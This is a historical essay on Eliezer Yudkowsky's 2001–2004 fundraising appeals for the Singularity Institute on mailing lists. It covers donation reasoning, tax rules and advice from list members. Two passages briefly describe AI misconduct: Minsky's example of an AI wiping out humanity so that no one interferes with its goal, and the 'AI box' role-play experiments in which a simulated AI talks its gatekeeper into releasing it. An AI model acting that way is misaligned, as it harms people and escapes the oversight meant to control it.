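# Eliezer Yudkowsky's fundraising appeals for the Singularity Institute on the SL4 mailing list, 2001–2004

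## How the Singularity Institute began and first asked for donations, 2000–2002

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small US nonprofit, in July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The Atkinses funded the institute at first. Between 2001 and 2004, Yudkowsky and his colleagues asked readers of a few internet mailing lists for donations, mainly to support his full-time work on Friendly AI, his term for AI whose goals are benevolent to humanity and stay that way. Much of the debate about what a donation was worth took place in this early period, before the institute badly needed donations.

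### The founders and their readers

Yudkowsky was twenty when the institute began and had been writing about the Singularity since 1996. The institute used the term to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Many of his readers were on the Extropians list. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a retrospective on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the list's members as techno-optimist, transhumanist libertarians. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *The Extropian Creed* (2000), portrayed them as computer enthusiasts who wanted all technology to advance as fast as possible, without government interference.

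The second list, SL4, was newer and narrower. Its first email was sent on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four" and comes from Yudkowsky's scale ranking future technologies by how alarming people find them. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". SL4 was for people at the top of the scale, and its moderators preferred advanced topics to the basics. The two lists shared many readers. The Extropy Institute (ExI), the nonprofit associated with the Extropians, lent the server for SL4's first live chat in February 2002, according to *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*.

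Yudkowsky was thinking about funding before he had an institute. In April 1999 he announced a restricted list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible by pooling their time, brains, influence and money. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that the pool looked "rather oversupplied with brains relative to money", so he would relax the entry standards for any millionaire with a passing interest. That September, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians how ExI and the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, had started and where they had found their early funders. His long essay *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) then proposed an institution of his own.

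Brian and Sabine Atkins also came from the Extropians list. In *To D. Brin*, Brian Atkins (2000) told the list in March 2000 that he would welcome an organisation that helped to get such projects funded. He and Sabine founded the institute with Yudkowsky on 27 July 2000. In *Introducing another Atkins*, Sabine Atkins (2000), by then a director of the institute, wrote that she had met her husband on the list.

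A week later, in *Research Fellowship rules?*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked the Extropians what paperwork a fellowship needed. Several people had advised the institute to avoid having employees. He thought a fellowship described his work well enough until the institute could start a coding project with several programmers, which he did not expect "for a while yet". Until then, supporting the institute largely meant paying him to think and write.

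### What the institute meant to build

In September 2000 Natasha Vita-More, a prominent transhumanist, asked whether the new institute existed to research the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky (2000) answered in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...*, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence," and said analysis had shown this to be significantly more promising than any other course open to them. In the same thread, Brian Atkins (2000) left conferences and spreading ideas to John Smart, another Singularity enthusiast. According to Timelines, the institute gave its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

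A self-improving or "seed" AI was designed to understand and modify its own workings repeatedly. Each improvement would make it better at making the next, until it passed human intelligence, so the programmers would have to write only the seed. Yudkowsky described the long-term aim in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, an April 2001 notice for the Foresight Institute, as designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level.

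The corresponding work on goals was called Friendly AI. Yudkowsky described an example that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had used at a meeting in 2000, in which an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to prevent interference. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, considered this an elementary stage of the problem, in which a subgoal overrides the goal it was meant to serve. He was already debating the subject with Goertzel on SL4. Goertzel pictured an AI that became smarter slowly, within an ordinary human economy, while Yudkowsky expected very rapid improvement and wanted a design that would be safe even then. In April 2001 the institute circulated a draft called "Friendly AI", which the Foresight Institute described in a notice as the first specific proposal for building a benevolent AI.

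### "Around a hundred times as much"

In October 2000 a member named Ian Arcatling complained to the Extropians that ExI, a separate organisation from the Singularity Institute, gave people nothing for their membership fee. Russell (2000), in *ExI Membership*, answered as ExI's operations officer that dues paid for conferences and projects. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: DON'T JOIN THE EXI! IT'S A SCAM.*, said that members should think of the fee as a gift to a worthy cause, though he admitted that he had felt a little ignored himself after sending in his $55.

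Around then Yudkowsky also wrote that "Your dollars accomplish around a hundred times as much". The original message is missing, but a reader who posted as Zero Powers quoted the words in disbelief, and Brian Atkins (2000) quoted the exchange in *Re: JOIN THE EXI! FUND THE REVOLUTION!*. Yudkowsky's reply makes clear that he was comparing gifts to ExI, not the Singularity Institute, with gifts to the Red Cross.

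In his reply, he supposed that ExI would spend $1 million in all the years before the Singularity and contribute a hundredth of one percent to a good outcome. With six billion people alive, that contribution would be worth 600,000 lives, or six lives for every $10. He got the same figure by supposing that ExI's existence would bring the Singularity four days closer; elsewhere he put the world's deaths at about 150,000 a day. He thought the Red Cross would struggle to save six more lives with another $1,000, and the ratio of $1,000 to $10 gives the factor of a hundred.

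The arithmetic is right, but the hundredth of one percent and the four days are both suppositions. The advantage over the Red Cross would disappear if ExI's contribution were one part in a million instead of one in ten thousand or, in the second version, if ExI hastened the Singularity by about an hour instead of four days. Nobody in the exchange had a way to tell which figures were closer to the truth.

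Samantha Atkins, a software developer unrelated to the founders, objected for a different reason. She hoped Yudkowsky was joking, because it was far from clear that reaching the Singularity would save billions of lives rather than destroy them. If she was right, the sum could be negative. Brian Atkins replied that Yudkowsky meant a friendly Singularity, and that ExI helped bring that about by giving people a place to discuss the danger. He then partly withdrew the point by adding that AI researchers went off and did "clueless stuff" anyway.

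Zero Powers still thought the estimate of ExI's good works was too high. Another reader, Brent Allsop, tried what he hoped were conservative numbers: $10,000 to ExI might let one more person live forever, while $10,000 to the Red Cross might give a hundred people ten extra years each. Both responses appear in Toth (2000), *Re: DON'T JOIN THE EXI! IT'S A SCAM.* An endless life outweighs any finite number of extra years, however, so the dollar figures hardly matter. Allsop seems to have noticed this, as he compared his reasoning to a church's case for spending on converts before aid and joked that it worked for him because he was right.

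### Tax-exempt status and the argument from leverage

As of 8 April 2001, donors to the institute could deduct their gifts from taxable income. Yudkowsky told the Extropians list in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001) that the institute was now a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors could pay by cheque or through PayPal. He set no target and did not say what the money would buy, so the message is more an announcement than an appeal.

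Yudkowsky made the argument for giving three weeks later, in a dispute with Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could know when the Singularity would come or what it would do. Goertzel wrote that if it took thirty years, educating the poor now could do a great deal of good in the meantime. Yudkowsky (2001) answered in *Re: Maximizing results of efforts* that the world was spending tens of thousands of times as much on shipping food to the poor as on direct efforts to bring about the Singularity. He concluded that money for the Singularity was nowhere near the point of diminishing returns. It was at the "Point of Enormous Leverage", he argued, and moving any of it to the aid charity CARE would be eating the seed grain. He defended ExI by name as the recipient, although his own institute was open for donations.

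He had used a version of this argument a year before. In *The Brin/Kelly challenge*, he reasoned that giving food parcels to a billion people takes a million people to hand them out, whereas one research team can produce an innovation that a billion people use. In October 2001, in *Re: Posthuman Politics*, he contrasted political movements that need a majority of the population with a research project, which needs only serious funding and serious people. This theory of change was convenient for someone whose audience was a few mailing lists, but it could still be right.

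Yudkowsky concluded more from the comparison of budgets than it supports. Neglect is a reason to think that the next dollar for a project will do more than a later one. It doesn't show that the first dollars will do more good than money spent on food or schooling, because that depends on whether the project works at all, which was part of what Goertzel doubted.

On 23 June 2001, a week after meeting some of SL4's readers at ExI's Extro 5 conference, Goertzel wrote to the list about his own start-up, which would apply his AI to genetic data. In *Cognitive Bioscience* (2001) he invited investments of $1,000 to $1 million. His immediate goal was $100,000, enough to pay six engineers in Brazil for six months. People who preferred to fund pure research could donate to his nonprofit, the Real AI Institute. He acknowledged that his last company, Webmind, had failed and that it was a bad time to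 raise money.

Within about eight months, ExI had asked the same few readers for dues, the Singularity Institute had offered them a tax deduction, and Goertzel had offered them a chance of profit. There is no evidence that anyone gave less to one because they gave to another, but the lists were small, and most subscribers who cared about advanced AI would have known all three. No appeal to SL4 by the institute itself has turned up from January 2001 through October 2002.

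### Whether one person's money matters

In an April 2002 thread on the Extropians list called "Immortality and Personal Finance", Dan Fabulich asked whether his own financial contribution to immortality research would probably matter a lot or fairly little.

In his first reply, Yudkowsky (2002) said the answer depended on what the giver cared about. An altruist, he argued, should count himself as one six-billionth of what is at stake. Yudkowsky was fairly sure he could do more than a six-billionth of the work of bringing about the Singularity, so working for others mattered more than working for his own happiness. He thought the enormous number of people who might live in the future strengthened the case. Someone who values his own welfare above other people's, but gives theirs some weight, should reach nearly the same conclusion because there are so many other people.

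Yudkowsky thought that a purely selfish person who could make very little difference should devote everything to his own survival, and that any purely selfish person should sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the body after death in the hope of later revival. Most people, he thought, divide their effort between themselves and others. They should put all the effort meant for others into the Singularity and the rest into whatever makes them happy.

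Fabulich replied the next day that this had largely missed the point. He was not sure the Singularity would ever happen. In *Re: Immortality and Personal Finance*, Fabulich (2002) asked whether to plan his life like a "fatalist", who expects to die and looks after the people nearby, or like someone whose efforts might change the outcome. A person who chose the second course and was wrong would have worked hard for nothing and been less happy. He asked again whether he would "personally matter a lot" or "a little".

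Yudkowsky's second answer was that, for an altruist, confidence in the Singularity hardly matters compared with the difference one person makes to its chances. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Immortality and Personal Finance*, gave the example of raising the chance from 5% to 5.001%, or from 95% to 95.001%. Either increase amounts to 0.001% of six billion lives, or 60,000 people. He accepted that all the effort might come to nothing but called it a good bet. When the novelist Damien Broderick pointed to the satisfaction of meaningful work, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in the same thread that philanthropy aims to help as many people as possible, and that feeling good about it is only a help along the way.

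This settles part of Fabulich's question, because it explains why an altruist might reasonably give even if his influence is tiny. The required influence can be much smaller than in Yudkowsky's example. By his figure, the Red Cross saves six lives for $1,000, so a $1,000 gift to the Institute would do equally well if it raised the chance of a good outcome by only one in a billion.

Fabulich had asked how large an effect his money would have, the part he cared about most, and he got no answer. The thousandth of one percent was an illustration, not tied to any donation. Yudkowsky did say that individuals could have a substantial effect because so few people were paying attention, but he was working on the problem directly himself. For a programmer who gives part of his salary, the effect depends on who receives the money and what they do next, and neither reply discussed that. Yudkowsky also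 did not ask for money in the thread.

### Why small donations matter

A more practical answer followed in the autumn, in a web page called "Why Small Donations Matter". Yudkowsky (2002) announced it to the Extropians list on 1 October 2002, in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, as one of a batch of new pages on the institute's website. The 2002 text is missing, although the institute's May 2004 bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, still linked to a page called "Why Even Small Donations Matter". A quotation from 2011 appears to preserve a passage from the missing text. The passage is the fifth in a numbered series of points, and its argument depends on US tax law.

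A public charity has to draw enough of its support from the public, or it becomes a private foundation, with stricter rules and less generous tax treatment for its donors. In 2002 the tax authority looked at support over four years. The period changed to five years in 2008, which suggests that the passage is older than the 2011 quotation. Gifts from any one donor count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support, and a married couple counts as one donor. A charity qualifies if public support makes up at least a third of the total. Between 10% and a third, it can still qualify if it shows in other ways that it is publicly supported.

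If a charity receives $100,000 over the four years and one donor gives $60,000 of it, only $2,000 of that donor's money, or 2% of the total, counts as public support. The other $58,000 still counts towards the total, so it lowers the percentage. If the remaining $40,000 comes in gifts of less than $2,000 per person, all of it counts, and the charity passes with public support of $42,000, or 42%. But if a second donor gives $30,000 of that $40,000, public support falls to $14,000, or 14%, made up of $2,000 from each large donor and $10,000 from everyone else, and the charity has to argue its case.

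If a charity has one big donor and all its other donors are small, each dollar from the small donors therefore allows the big donor to give about $2.19 while keeping public support above a third of the total, or $11.50 while keeping it above 10%. In the quoted passage the institute described itself as "running short on public support", as one would expect of an organisation that a married couple had paid for.

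Donors now had a reason to send ten dollars that did not depend on anyone's guess about the odds of the Singularity, but that reason held only if a large donor had more to give. In November 2002, Yudkowsky announced in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* that the Atkinses could no longer support the institute.

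## The November 2002 appeal to replace the founders' money

Yudkowsky sent the appeal to the Extropians list on 7 November 2002. He quoted a notice above it from Brian Atkins, who wrote that a long series of personal financial problems had left him and Sabine unable to give the institute any more money. Atkins said they would stay on its board and stressed that they still thought the institute well worth helping. Donations already in the institute's main fund were unaffected, but the Research Fellowship, the stipend for Yudkowsky's full-time work, now needed funding from someone else.

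Atkins's message is missing apart from this quotation. Yudkowsky may well have posted the appeal to SL4, since he had announced a major paper there in April, but neither a copy nor a reply from SL4 has turned up. The responses described below all come from the Extropians list.

### What the Fellowship cost

The Atkinses had paid $24,000 a year and let Yudkowsky live rent-free on property they owned. He guessed that replacing this would take about $32,000 a year. He could survive on $24,000, though he would probably have to give up conferences. One of the institute's earlier major donors, whom he did not name, had paid for four more months, from November 2002 through February 2003, which comes to $8,000 at the old rate.

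If no one else came forward, Yudkowsky planned to keep working full-time and live on his savings until they reached a "danger point". He would then look for a job that left him enough mental energy for some of the work. He would count that as a failure, because he thought nobody could realistically do the work part-time.

Yudkowsky planned to keep working full-time until his savings ran out, so a gift that winter would mostly have delayed the day he had to find a job. He did not say how much he had saved, so readers could not tell whether that day was a few months or a few years away. He also gave no argument for his view of part-time work. If he could have done half as much work in the evenings while holding a job, the $32,000 would have paid for only the other half.

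Yudkowsky asked readers to think about the Singularity and Friendly AI and decide whether they wanted to see further progress. He wrote that the Fellowship had already led to substantial progress in building a Singularity movement and working out the theory of Friendly AI, and that much remained to be done on both. He did not say what he expected to finish in the next year. Nor did he use the calculation with which he had defended giving in earlier debates, by which a $32,000 Fellowship had to raise the chance of a good outcome by only about one in 31 million to match a donation to the Red Cross.

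### Foundations, individuals and the Fellowship fund

Yudkowsky expected little from large private foundations. He thought most of them had areas of interest too narrow for a project like his. They also took many months to pay out and were run by committees whose members were "afraid of looking foolish to each other". The delay was a real obstacle for someone with four months' money. His remark about committees is harder to assess, because a committee may also turn down a proposal when its members cannot tell whether it is any good.

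He made an exception for Ashoka, which supports individual social entrepreneurs, and had already asked someone to consider nominating him. He asked readers not to spoil his chances by flooding the organization with nominations.

Yudkowsky most wanted to find a small foundation or a donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose donor recommends the grants), where one or two people could decide quickly without answering to anyone. He thought individuals were the most likely source. He asked readers who knew someone both reachable and interested to tell him, or to approach the person themselves if they were friends. He did not want to hear that it would be nice if Bill Gates donated.

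In effect, Yudkowsky was looking for another couple like the Atkinses, and finding one would have brought back the tax problem behind "Why Small Donations Matter". If one person or private foundation gave $32,000 a year, the institute would have needed about $14,600 a year in small gifts to keep its public support above a third. Yudkowsky said he would welcome partial funding for the Fellowship and one-off as well as regular gifts, but he did not mention the tax rule.

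Yudkowsky explained that because he was both the institute's Research Fellow and one of its directors, it would pay him only from the Fellowship fund, which consisted of donations that donors had expressly released for that purpose. The institute had adopted this policy although the law did not require it. Anyone who wanted to pay for his work therefore had to say so when giving.

The rule stopped a director from helping to vote himself donors' money, but it also made fundraising harder. A $50 PayPal donation sent without a note went into a main fund that could not pay Yudkowsky, even if he was about to start looking for a job. The institute seems to have followed the policy, at least on paper. *SIAI—An Examination* (Brandon Reinhart, 2011) cites a note in the institute's tax returns that no public funds had gone into Yudkowsky's research grants, because he was also an officer. That fits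 the rule if "public funds" meant general donations.

### Finney and the case for a degree

Yudkowsky had written that foundations were now a better prospect because the institute had a specific "subproject" that needed money immediately. Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption software, asked that afternoon what the subproject was. Yudkowsky replied that it was the Fellowship itself, which had a clear budget and could start at once.

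Finney (2002), in *Re: Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, also suggested that Yudkowsky use the interruption to list what he had accomplished in the past year or two, compare it with his earlier goals and set new ones for the next 12 to 24 months. Finney thought anyone considering funding him would want to see that. He also advised Yudkowsky to get a degree, as Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist who co-founded the Foresight Institute, had done. He wrote that, sadly, credentials often matter more than the quality of someone's ideas in getting them taken seriously. Finney realised that this might look like a detour to someone who still expected the Singularity in 2008, but he had never found that date credible.

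In *The nature of academia*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied at length to the advice to get a degree. He thought Drexler's career was one of the main reasons not to get one. Drexler had played by the rules, earned his doctorate and written *Nanosystems*, a technical book on molecular machines. As far as Yudkowsky could tell, none of this had helped Drexler at all. The people who had mocked nanotechnology without giving any numbers kept mocking it, and Drexler still could not win against Richard Smalley, a chemist with a Nobel Prize whose objections Yudkowsky considered purely intuitive.

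He concluded from this that scientists will accept an unwelcome theory once experiments support it, but that until then a famous name counts for more than any amount of mathematics. He thought AI was worse than chemistry, because its leading figures had made their names by winning arguments with almost no evidence on either side. He put his chance of convincing academic AI researchers of his theory at "effectively zero" until he had a working AI to show them. If he spent four or eight years on a doctorate, he expected the sceptics to ask for experimental proof instead, and he thought the institute could recruit someone who already had a doctorate.

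Drexler's case is some evidence that a doctorate does not silence committed critics, but Finney claimed only that a degree would make money easier to raise. Yudkowsky allowed that one or two people who had sincerely asked Drexler for a degree may have changed their minds once he had it. One or two new supporters might have been enough to pay for the Fellowship. Yudkowsky's argument that a degree would take too long is much better. A degree could not have helped someone whose money ran out in February, and if the work was as urgent as he believed, several years was a very long delay.

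In his reply about 2008, Yudkowsky imagined that in that year it suddenly looked likely that tremendous computing power would arrive by 2010, and that people needed a complete theory of Friendly AI right away. He asked whether he could then have "those six years back". His argument holds even if 2008 was an unlikely date, as long as the chance was large enough to be worth preparing for. Finney doubted that it was, and Yudkowsky did not give a figure. As it turned out, Yudkowsky would have had time for the degree, though neither man could have known that in 2002.

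Yudkowsky had not changed his mind by 2008, when he argued in *Is That Your True Rejection?* that people who dismiss a strange idea because its author has no doctorate have usually already rejected it for some other reason, so a doctorate would not win them over. He again used Drexler as his example. A commenter objected that a doctorate can be relevant, as can the opinions of people with doctorates who have reviewed the work. The commenter added that experts who could build on the work matter far more than the average person. Anders Sandberg had made a similar point in 2002.

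### Sandberg's warning about working alone

Yudkowsky had told Finney that the strength of seed AI was the theory. He said that readers of his paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" would either "get it" or not, and that knowing who had written it would not change the minds of those who didn't. He had announced the paper, a chapter for a book that Goertzel was co-editing, on SL4 in April.

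Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience researcher and fellow transhumanist, thought this approach was wrong. In *Re: The nature of academia*, Sandberg (2002) pointed out that it demanded brilliantly clear writing, which even Einstein had not managed. A reader who had misunderstood one term would conclude that he did not get it and never come back. Readers also judge a paper by the works it cites, its terminology, and the experiments and models it uses, so a paper that stands entirely alone has to do much more to convince anyone that it matters.

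Sandberg feared that Yudkowsky would end up like Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur who had spent years developing his own theory of science largely by himself. Yudkowsky might work in relative isolation for decades, publishing papers that other researchers ignored. Then he would read in the newspaper that someone in the mainstream had had the same idea, attracted funding and clever postdocs, and succeeded, leaving him with a footnote at best.

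The footnote did not worry Yudkowsky at all. "Write me out of the history books; fine," he replied. He worried about failing to build an AI, or someone else building an unfriendly one first. He needed to persuade only enough people to help build the seed, not a majority of the field. He had been considering a paper on the evolutionary psychology of general intelligence for a journal of behavioural and brain science, but writing it would take a couple of months away from Friendly AI and the institute. He expected the paper to interest a few people and earn him a little prestige. He would write it if that seemed the best use of his time.

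This addresses the part of Sandberg's warning about credit. But in the same message, Sandberg had also said that a research community supplies useful criticism and takes ideas in directions their author has not thought of. Yudkowsky called that a nice ideal that he did not see happening in practice. He wrote that he would have been happy to find even a handful of people who agreed with him for the right reasons.

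Sandberg answered a few hours later that their real disagreement was over how hard it was to make a seed AI. If Yudkowsky was right, a small, skilled group could build the seed and the rest would follow without further effort. Sandberg thought it was a messy problem that needed broad analysis and the work of many groups. He added that Yudkowsky had reason to court academics even if Yudkowsky was right about the difficulty. Persuading a small part of the scientific community would bring more brainpower and "potential for real funding", which would be enough if the seed needed as little as Yudkowsky believed.

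It did not require a university post or experimental proof either. Sandberg said that neuroscientists had taken up several ideas because they looked promising, and that researchers drop such ideas if nothing comes of them. He had liked "Levels of Organization" because, unlike many of Yudkowsky's earlier essays, it related his ideas to other people's work. This was probably the most useful advice in the thread for someone trying to raise $32,000, because following it meant writing more papers of a kind Yudkowsky had already shown he could write.

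### How a donor could check progress

In his reply to Finney, Yudkowsky quoted and answered the passages before and after the request for a list of accomplishments and goals, but left out the request itself. It was the easiest of Finney's points to meet, and there were accomplishments to list. Timelines gives the first full version of "Creating Friendly AI" in June 2001, the launch of a programming language called Flare that July, and the draft of "Levels of Organization" in April 2002. Yudkowsky had also run two "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and succeeded both times.

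Comparing these results with earlier goals would have been harder. Yudkowsky had set out his aims in "The Plan to Singularity", but he marked large parts of it obsolete in September 2000, after founding the institute and changing his ideas about AI. Flare had been one of the institute's main projects, and it officially ended in 2003. A donor could have learned something from an account of what happened to Flare.

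Brett Paatsch, an Australian subscriber who described himself as an AI sceptic, came closest to offering a lead. In *Re: The nature of academia*, Paatsch (2002) said he knew someone who funded young researchers in Australia and was particularly interested in AI. He warned that he almost certainly could not help, but he was willing to pass on some information. He asked for a precise account of the project and whether Yudkowsky could justify 2008, or even 2018, to an intelligent and sceptical investor. Paatsch agreed that readers would either understand the theory or not, but pointed out that people who don't understand a proposal look for credentials so that they won't look foolish for passing it on. He suggested bringing along someone with the right qualifications.

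Yudkowsky replied within the hour with links to "Levels of Organization" and to less academic reading on seed AI. He did not mention the date, the possible applications or Paatsch's contact, although he had asked the list that morning for introductions to individuals who might pay. He may have followed up privately.

Two days after the appeal, a subscriber named Rafal made the most detailed proposal. His message is missing, but John Grigg (2002), in *Re: The nature of academia*, quoted it and called it the wise advice that Yudkowsky had needed. Rafal did not think a doctorate would help and recommended something like a grant proposal, containing a research outline based on the existing papers, a detailed description of the first steps already taken, a list of modest intermediate goals for the funding period and a rough timetable. He argued that each goal reached would be evidence for funders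 and for Yudkowsky himself, who needed feedback from reality like any other scientist.

Yudkowsky had told Sandberg that experimental evidence was only "a way station", worth having if the institute needed to attract more attention. Rafal observed that Yudkowsky clearly was trying to attract attention, especially now. He wanted Yudkowsky to start a blog, publish every piece of code and write weekly summaries for non-technical readers. Volunteers could then help with minor problems, and enthusiasts could download small programs to play with.

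Yudkowsky had good reasons to reject some of this. The Fellowship paid mainly for theory, so there may have been little code to publish. Rafal also assumed that Yudkowsky had no need for secrecy because he was not after profits or patents, but publishing the code of a promising seed AI would have been a serious risk to someone who feared that others would build an unfriendly AI first. These objections don't apply to a timetable for papers, and Yudkowsky had a good record to point to there. He had told Sandberg that he delivered his chapter of Goertzel's book on time when everything else about the book was late. No reply from him to Rafal has turned up.

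Without a timetable, donors had to rely on their own opinion of "Levels of Organization". Few could have judged it well; Paatsch, for one, said he was ignorant of the state of the art. Even a reader who found it convincing could not have told, a year later, whether another $32,000 of work had brought a Friendly AI any closer. Finney, Sandberg and Rafal had each suggested a way for outsiders to find out without judging the theory themselves. Yudkowsky gave good reasons for not spending years on a doctorate, but he offered donors no other way to check his progress.

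### After February 2003

The stopgap donor's name does not appear in the surviving messages, and there is no record of who paid for the Fellowship after that money ran out. Somebody paid for at least part of it, since according to Reinhart the institute's tax returns list grants to Yudkowsky in every year from 2002 to 2005. Under the Fellowship rule, the money for 2003 should have come from donors who had released it for him. He may also have drawn on his savings, as he had planned.

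He was still working for the institute that spring. Timelines summarises an update he posted to SL4 on 30 April 2003, two months after the stopgap money was due to end, but the original is missing. He wrote that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about the theory and practice of rationality. The summary does not mention a request for money. No other appeal from 2003 has turned up on either list, nor have the names of any donors from that year.

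Yudkowsky's funding was not secure. In May 2004, eighteen months after the appeal, the Singularity Institute was still asking SL4's readers to help provide a "subsistence salary" for him.

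## The 2004 appeals: a $10,000 challenge and a call for regular donors

The request for a "subsistence salary" came from Tyler Emerson, who became the institute's executive director in March 2004. He had helped John Smart organise a Stanford conference on accelerating technology, according to a November 2005 copy of the institute's Wikipedia article, *Yudkowsky* (2005). His specialities included marketing and "relationship fundraising".

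On 18 May he posted the institute's first bulletin to SL4. In *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, Emerson (2004) asked larger donors to back a drive for Yudkowsky's salary, and asked everyone else who agreed with the institute's aims to start giving regularly.

### Matching gifts for Yudkowsky's salary

In a challenge grant, larger donors promise to match other people's gifts up to a fixed sum. Emerson did not have enough larger donors yet, so he began with a "Challenge Grant Challenge" to get $10,000 in pledges. Once he had them, the drive would run for 90 days and could raise up to $20,000, including the pledges. Jason Joachim had pledged the first $2,000.

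All of the money would go to Yudkowsky. $20,000 would cover ten months of his old stipend of $24,000 a year, or seven and a half months at the $32,000 a year he had thought he needed without free housing. Donors also knew where their money was going, which made the appeal simpler than the one in 2002, with its rule about releasing gifts for the Fellowship.

The match gave small donors a reason to act, since a $50 gift was supposed to bring in another $50. If the larger donors would have given the matching money anyway, though, a $50 gift raised the total by only $50. Joachim was already giving $150 a month without a match, and Emerson did not say what would happen to any part of the $2,000 that other gifts failed to match.

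A dollar-for-dollar match suited the institute's tax position, because the public-support rule allowed large donors to give more than one dollar for each dollar of small gifts. Emerson linked to the page on small donations but did not mention this advantage.

Because the challenge had two stages, readers who wanted their gifts matched had to wait until Emerson had all the pledges, and he didn't say when matching would begin. Elsewhere in the bulletin he asked them to start giving every month, but didn't say whether those gifts would count toward the challenge.

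### Why the salary came first

Emerson called Friendly AI theory the "cornerstone" of the institute's AI project and wrote that it had to be "sufficiently complete" before the project could responsibly begin. The institute's policy was not to start anything that might threaten humanity's existence without proof that the result would be good for all of humanity. A seed AI was such a project, and the theory behind any proof was Yudkowsky's work. On this argument, the project could not start until he had finished, and money for programmers or computers would do little good before then.

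That order makes sense if a seed AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed, because people might be unable to correct a mistake in its goals once it had outgrown its programmers. The institute had also tried building first. According to the 2005 Wikipedia article, it shelved the Flare programming language less than a year after launching it, well before the project officially ended in 2003. Its analysts had decided that inventing a new language for AI merely showed ignorance of the theory.

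To explain why the institute worked on AI, Emerson reprinted an answer from its list of frequently asked questions, which compared AI with neuroelectronics, the linking of brains to electronic devices. The institute thought that a small or medium-sized organisation could do more to advance AI, and that AI would probably arrive before brain-computer interfaces, so a safe Singularity required safe AI. This is a reason to work on Friendly AI, but not a reason to pay Yudkowsky in particular. For that, Emerson called him "one of the leading experts" and linked to a page on why his research mattered.

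Emerson was much bolder about the rest of the project, writing that the AI's design was "close to completion" and far more sophisticated than the one in "Levels of Organization". He said that much work remained on the Friendliness theory, but that the institute had made strong progress and was close enough to begin forming a development team. The team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky, and suitable volunteers might be able to start immediately, either part-time or full-time.

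If all this was true, the Friendliness theory was the main thing missing, which strengthened the case for the salary. Readers had no good way to check. "Levels of Organization" was still the most detailed public account of the design in November 2005, according to the Wikipedia article, and the institute was then only "tentatively planning" to use C++ or Java when full-scale programming began. The institute had promised to wait for the theory, so the delay does not prove that the design was far from finished in 2004. But Emerson gave no date for the theory either. It is hard to see what full-time programmers would have built in the meantime, or how the institute would have paid them when it was still trying to raise one subsistence salary.

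That month Yudkowsky also released "Collective Volition", which described how an AI might work out people's true preferences from what they do. Timelines quotes his joke that the text should not become badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. Rafal had advised him in 2002 to give donors a rough timetable, but nothing closer to one than this joke has turned up.

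In *RE: I'm making my move! A new AGI Project is born*, one SL4 subscriber told Goertzel that his business-oriented approach to raising money was "far smarter" than the Singularity Institute's. The subscriber believed that a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think about any subject rather than perform one task, needed a series of modest applications with clear results and some commercial value to keep its funding. The subscriber was considering a theorem-proving program as a first step.

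Such products would have given funders the regular evidence of progress that Rafal had wanted. They would also have taken Yudkowsky away from the theory, and the institute's policy was that nobody could start on the seed AI until the theory was ready.

### The donors of March and April 2004

Emerson thanked nine donors for their support in March and April and listed what each had given. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 and Mikko Rauhala $1,200. Michael Wilson and an anonymous donor gave $200 each. Wilson was probably the British software engineer whom the institute announced as its second researcher on 1 June. The other five gave monthly: Joachim $150, David Hansen $100, and Jason Abu-Aitah, Aaron McBride and Ashley Thomas $10 each.

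If the monthly donors paid in both months, the institute received $9,160, 76% of it from Evans. The other donors together gave about $1,080 a month, a little over half the cost of the old stipend. Emerson did not indicate which gifts the donors had released for the Fellowship, so some of the money may not have been available for Yudkowsky.

The monthly gifts totaled $280, or $3,360 a year, which was 14% of the old stipend. Joachim and Hansen gave $250 of the $280. Emerson asked every "in-principle supporter" to become a regular donor, whether they could afford $10 or $1,000. At $10 a month, the institute would have needed 200 people to pay for a $24,000 Fellowship, and it had three.

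A fully successful challenge and a year of the existing monthly gifts would have brought in $23,360, almost as much as the old stipend, so the bulletin's two requests made a workable plan for one year. To keep Yudkowsky working after that, the institute would have had to repeat the challenge, attract many more monthly donors or find someone else like Evans.

Evans, at least, remained a donor. By January 2011 he and Jaan Tallinn were matching $125,000 of other people's gifts, according to MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011). MIRI also named Evans and Joachim as sponsors of another $100,000 match.

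### What the challenge raised

The drive seems to have gone better than Emerson planned. According to the 2005 Wikipedia article, the institute ran a "Fellowship Challenge Grant" from July to October 2004 and raised $35,000 over three months. The purpose, matching format and length all fit the drive Emerson announced in May, so this was almost certainly the same drive under a shorter name. If so, he found the matching donors within about ten weeks.

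Yet $35,000 is $15,000 more than the drive could have raised on the announced terms. Larger donors may have pledged $17,500, and other donors may have matched all of it. Or the larger donors may have pledged $10,000, as planned, while others gave $25,000, continuing after the matching money ran out. In the second case, small donors alone would have paid for about a year of Yudkowsky's time at the old rate. No breakdown has turned up, and Joachim is the only matching donor whose name survives.

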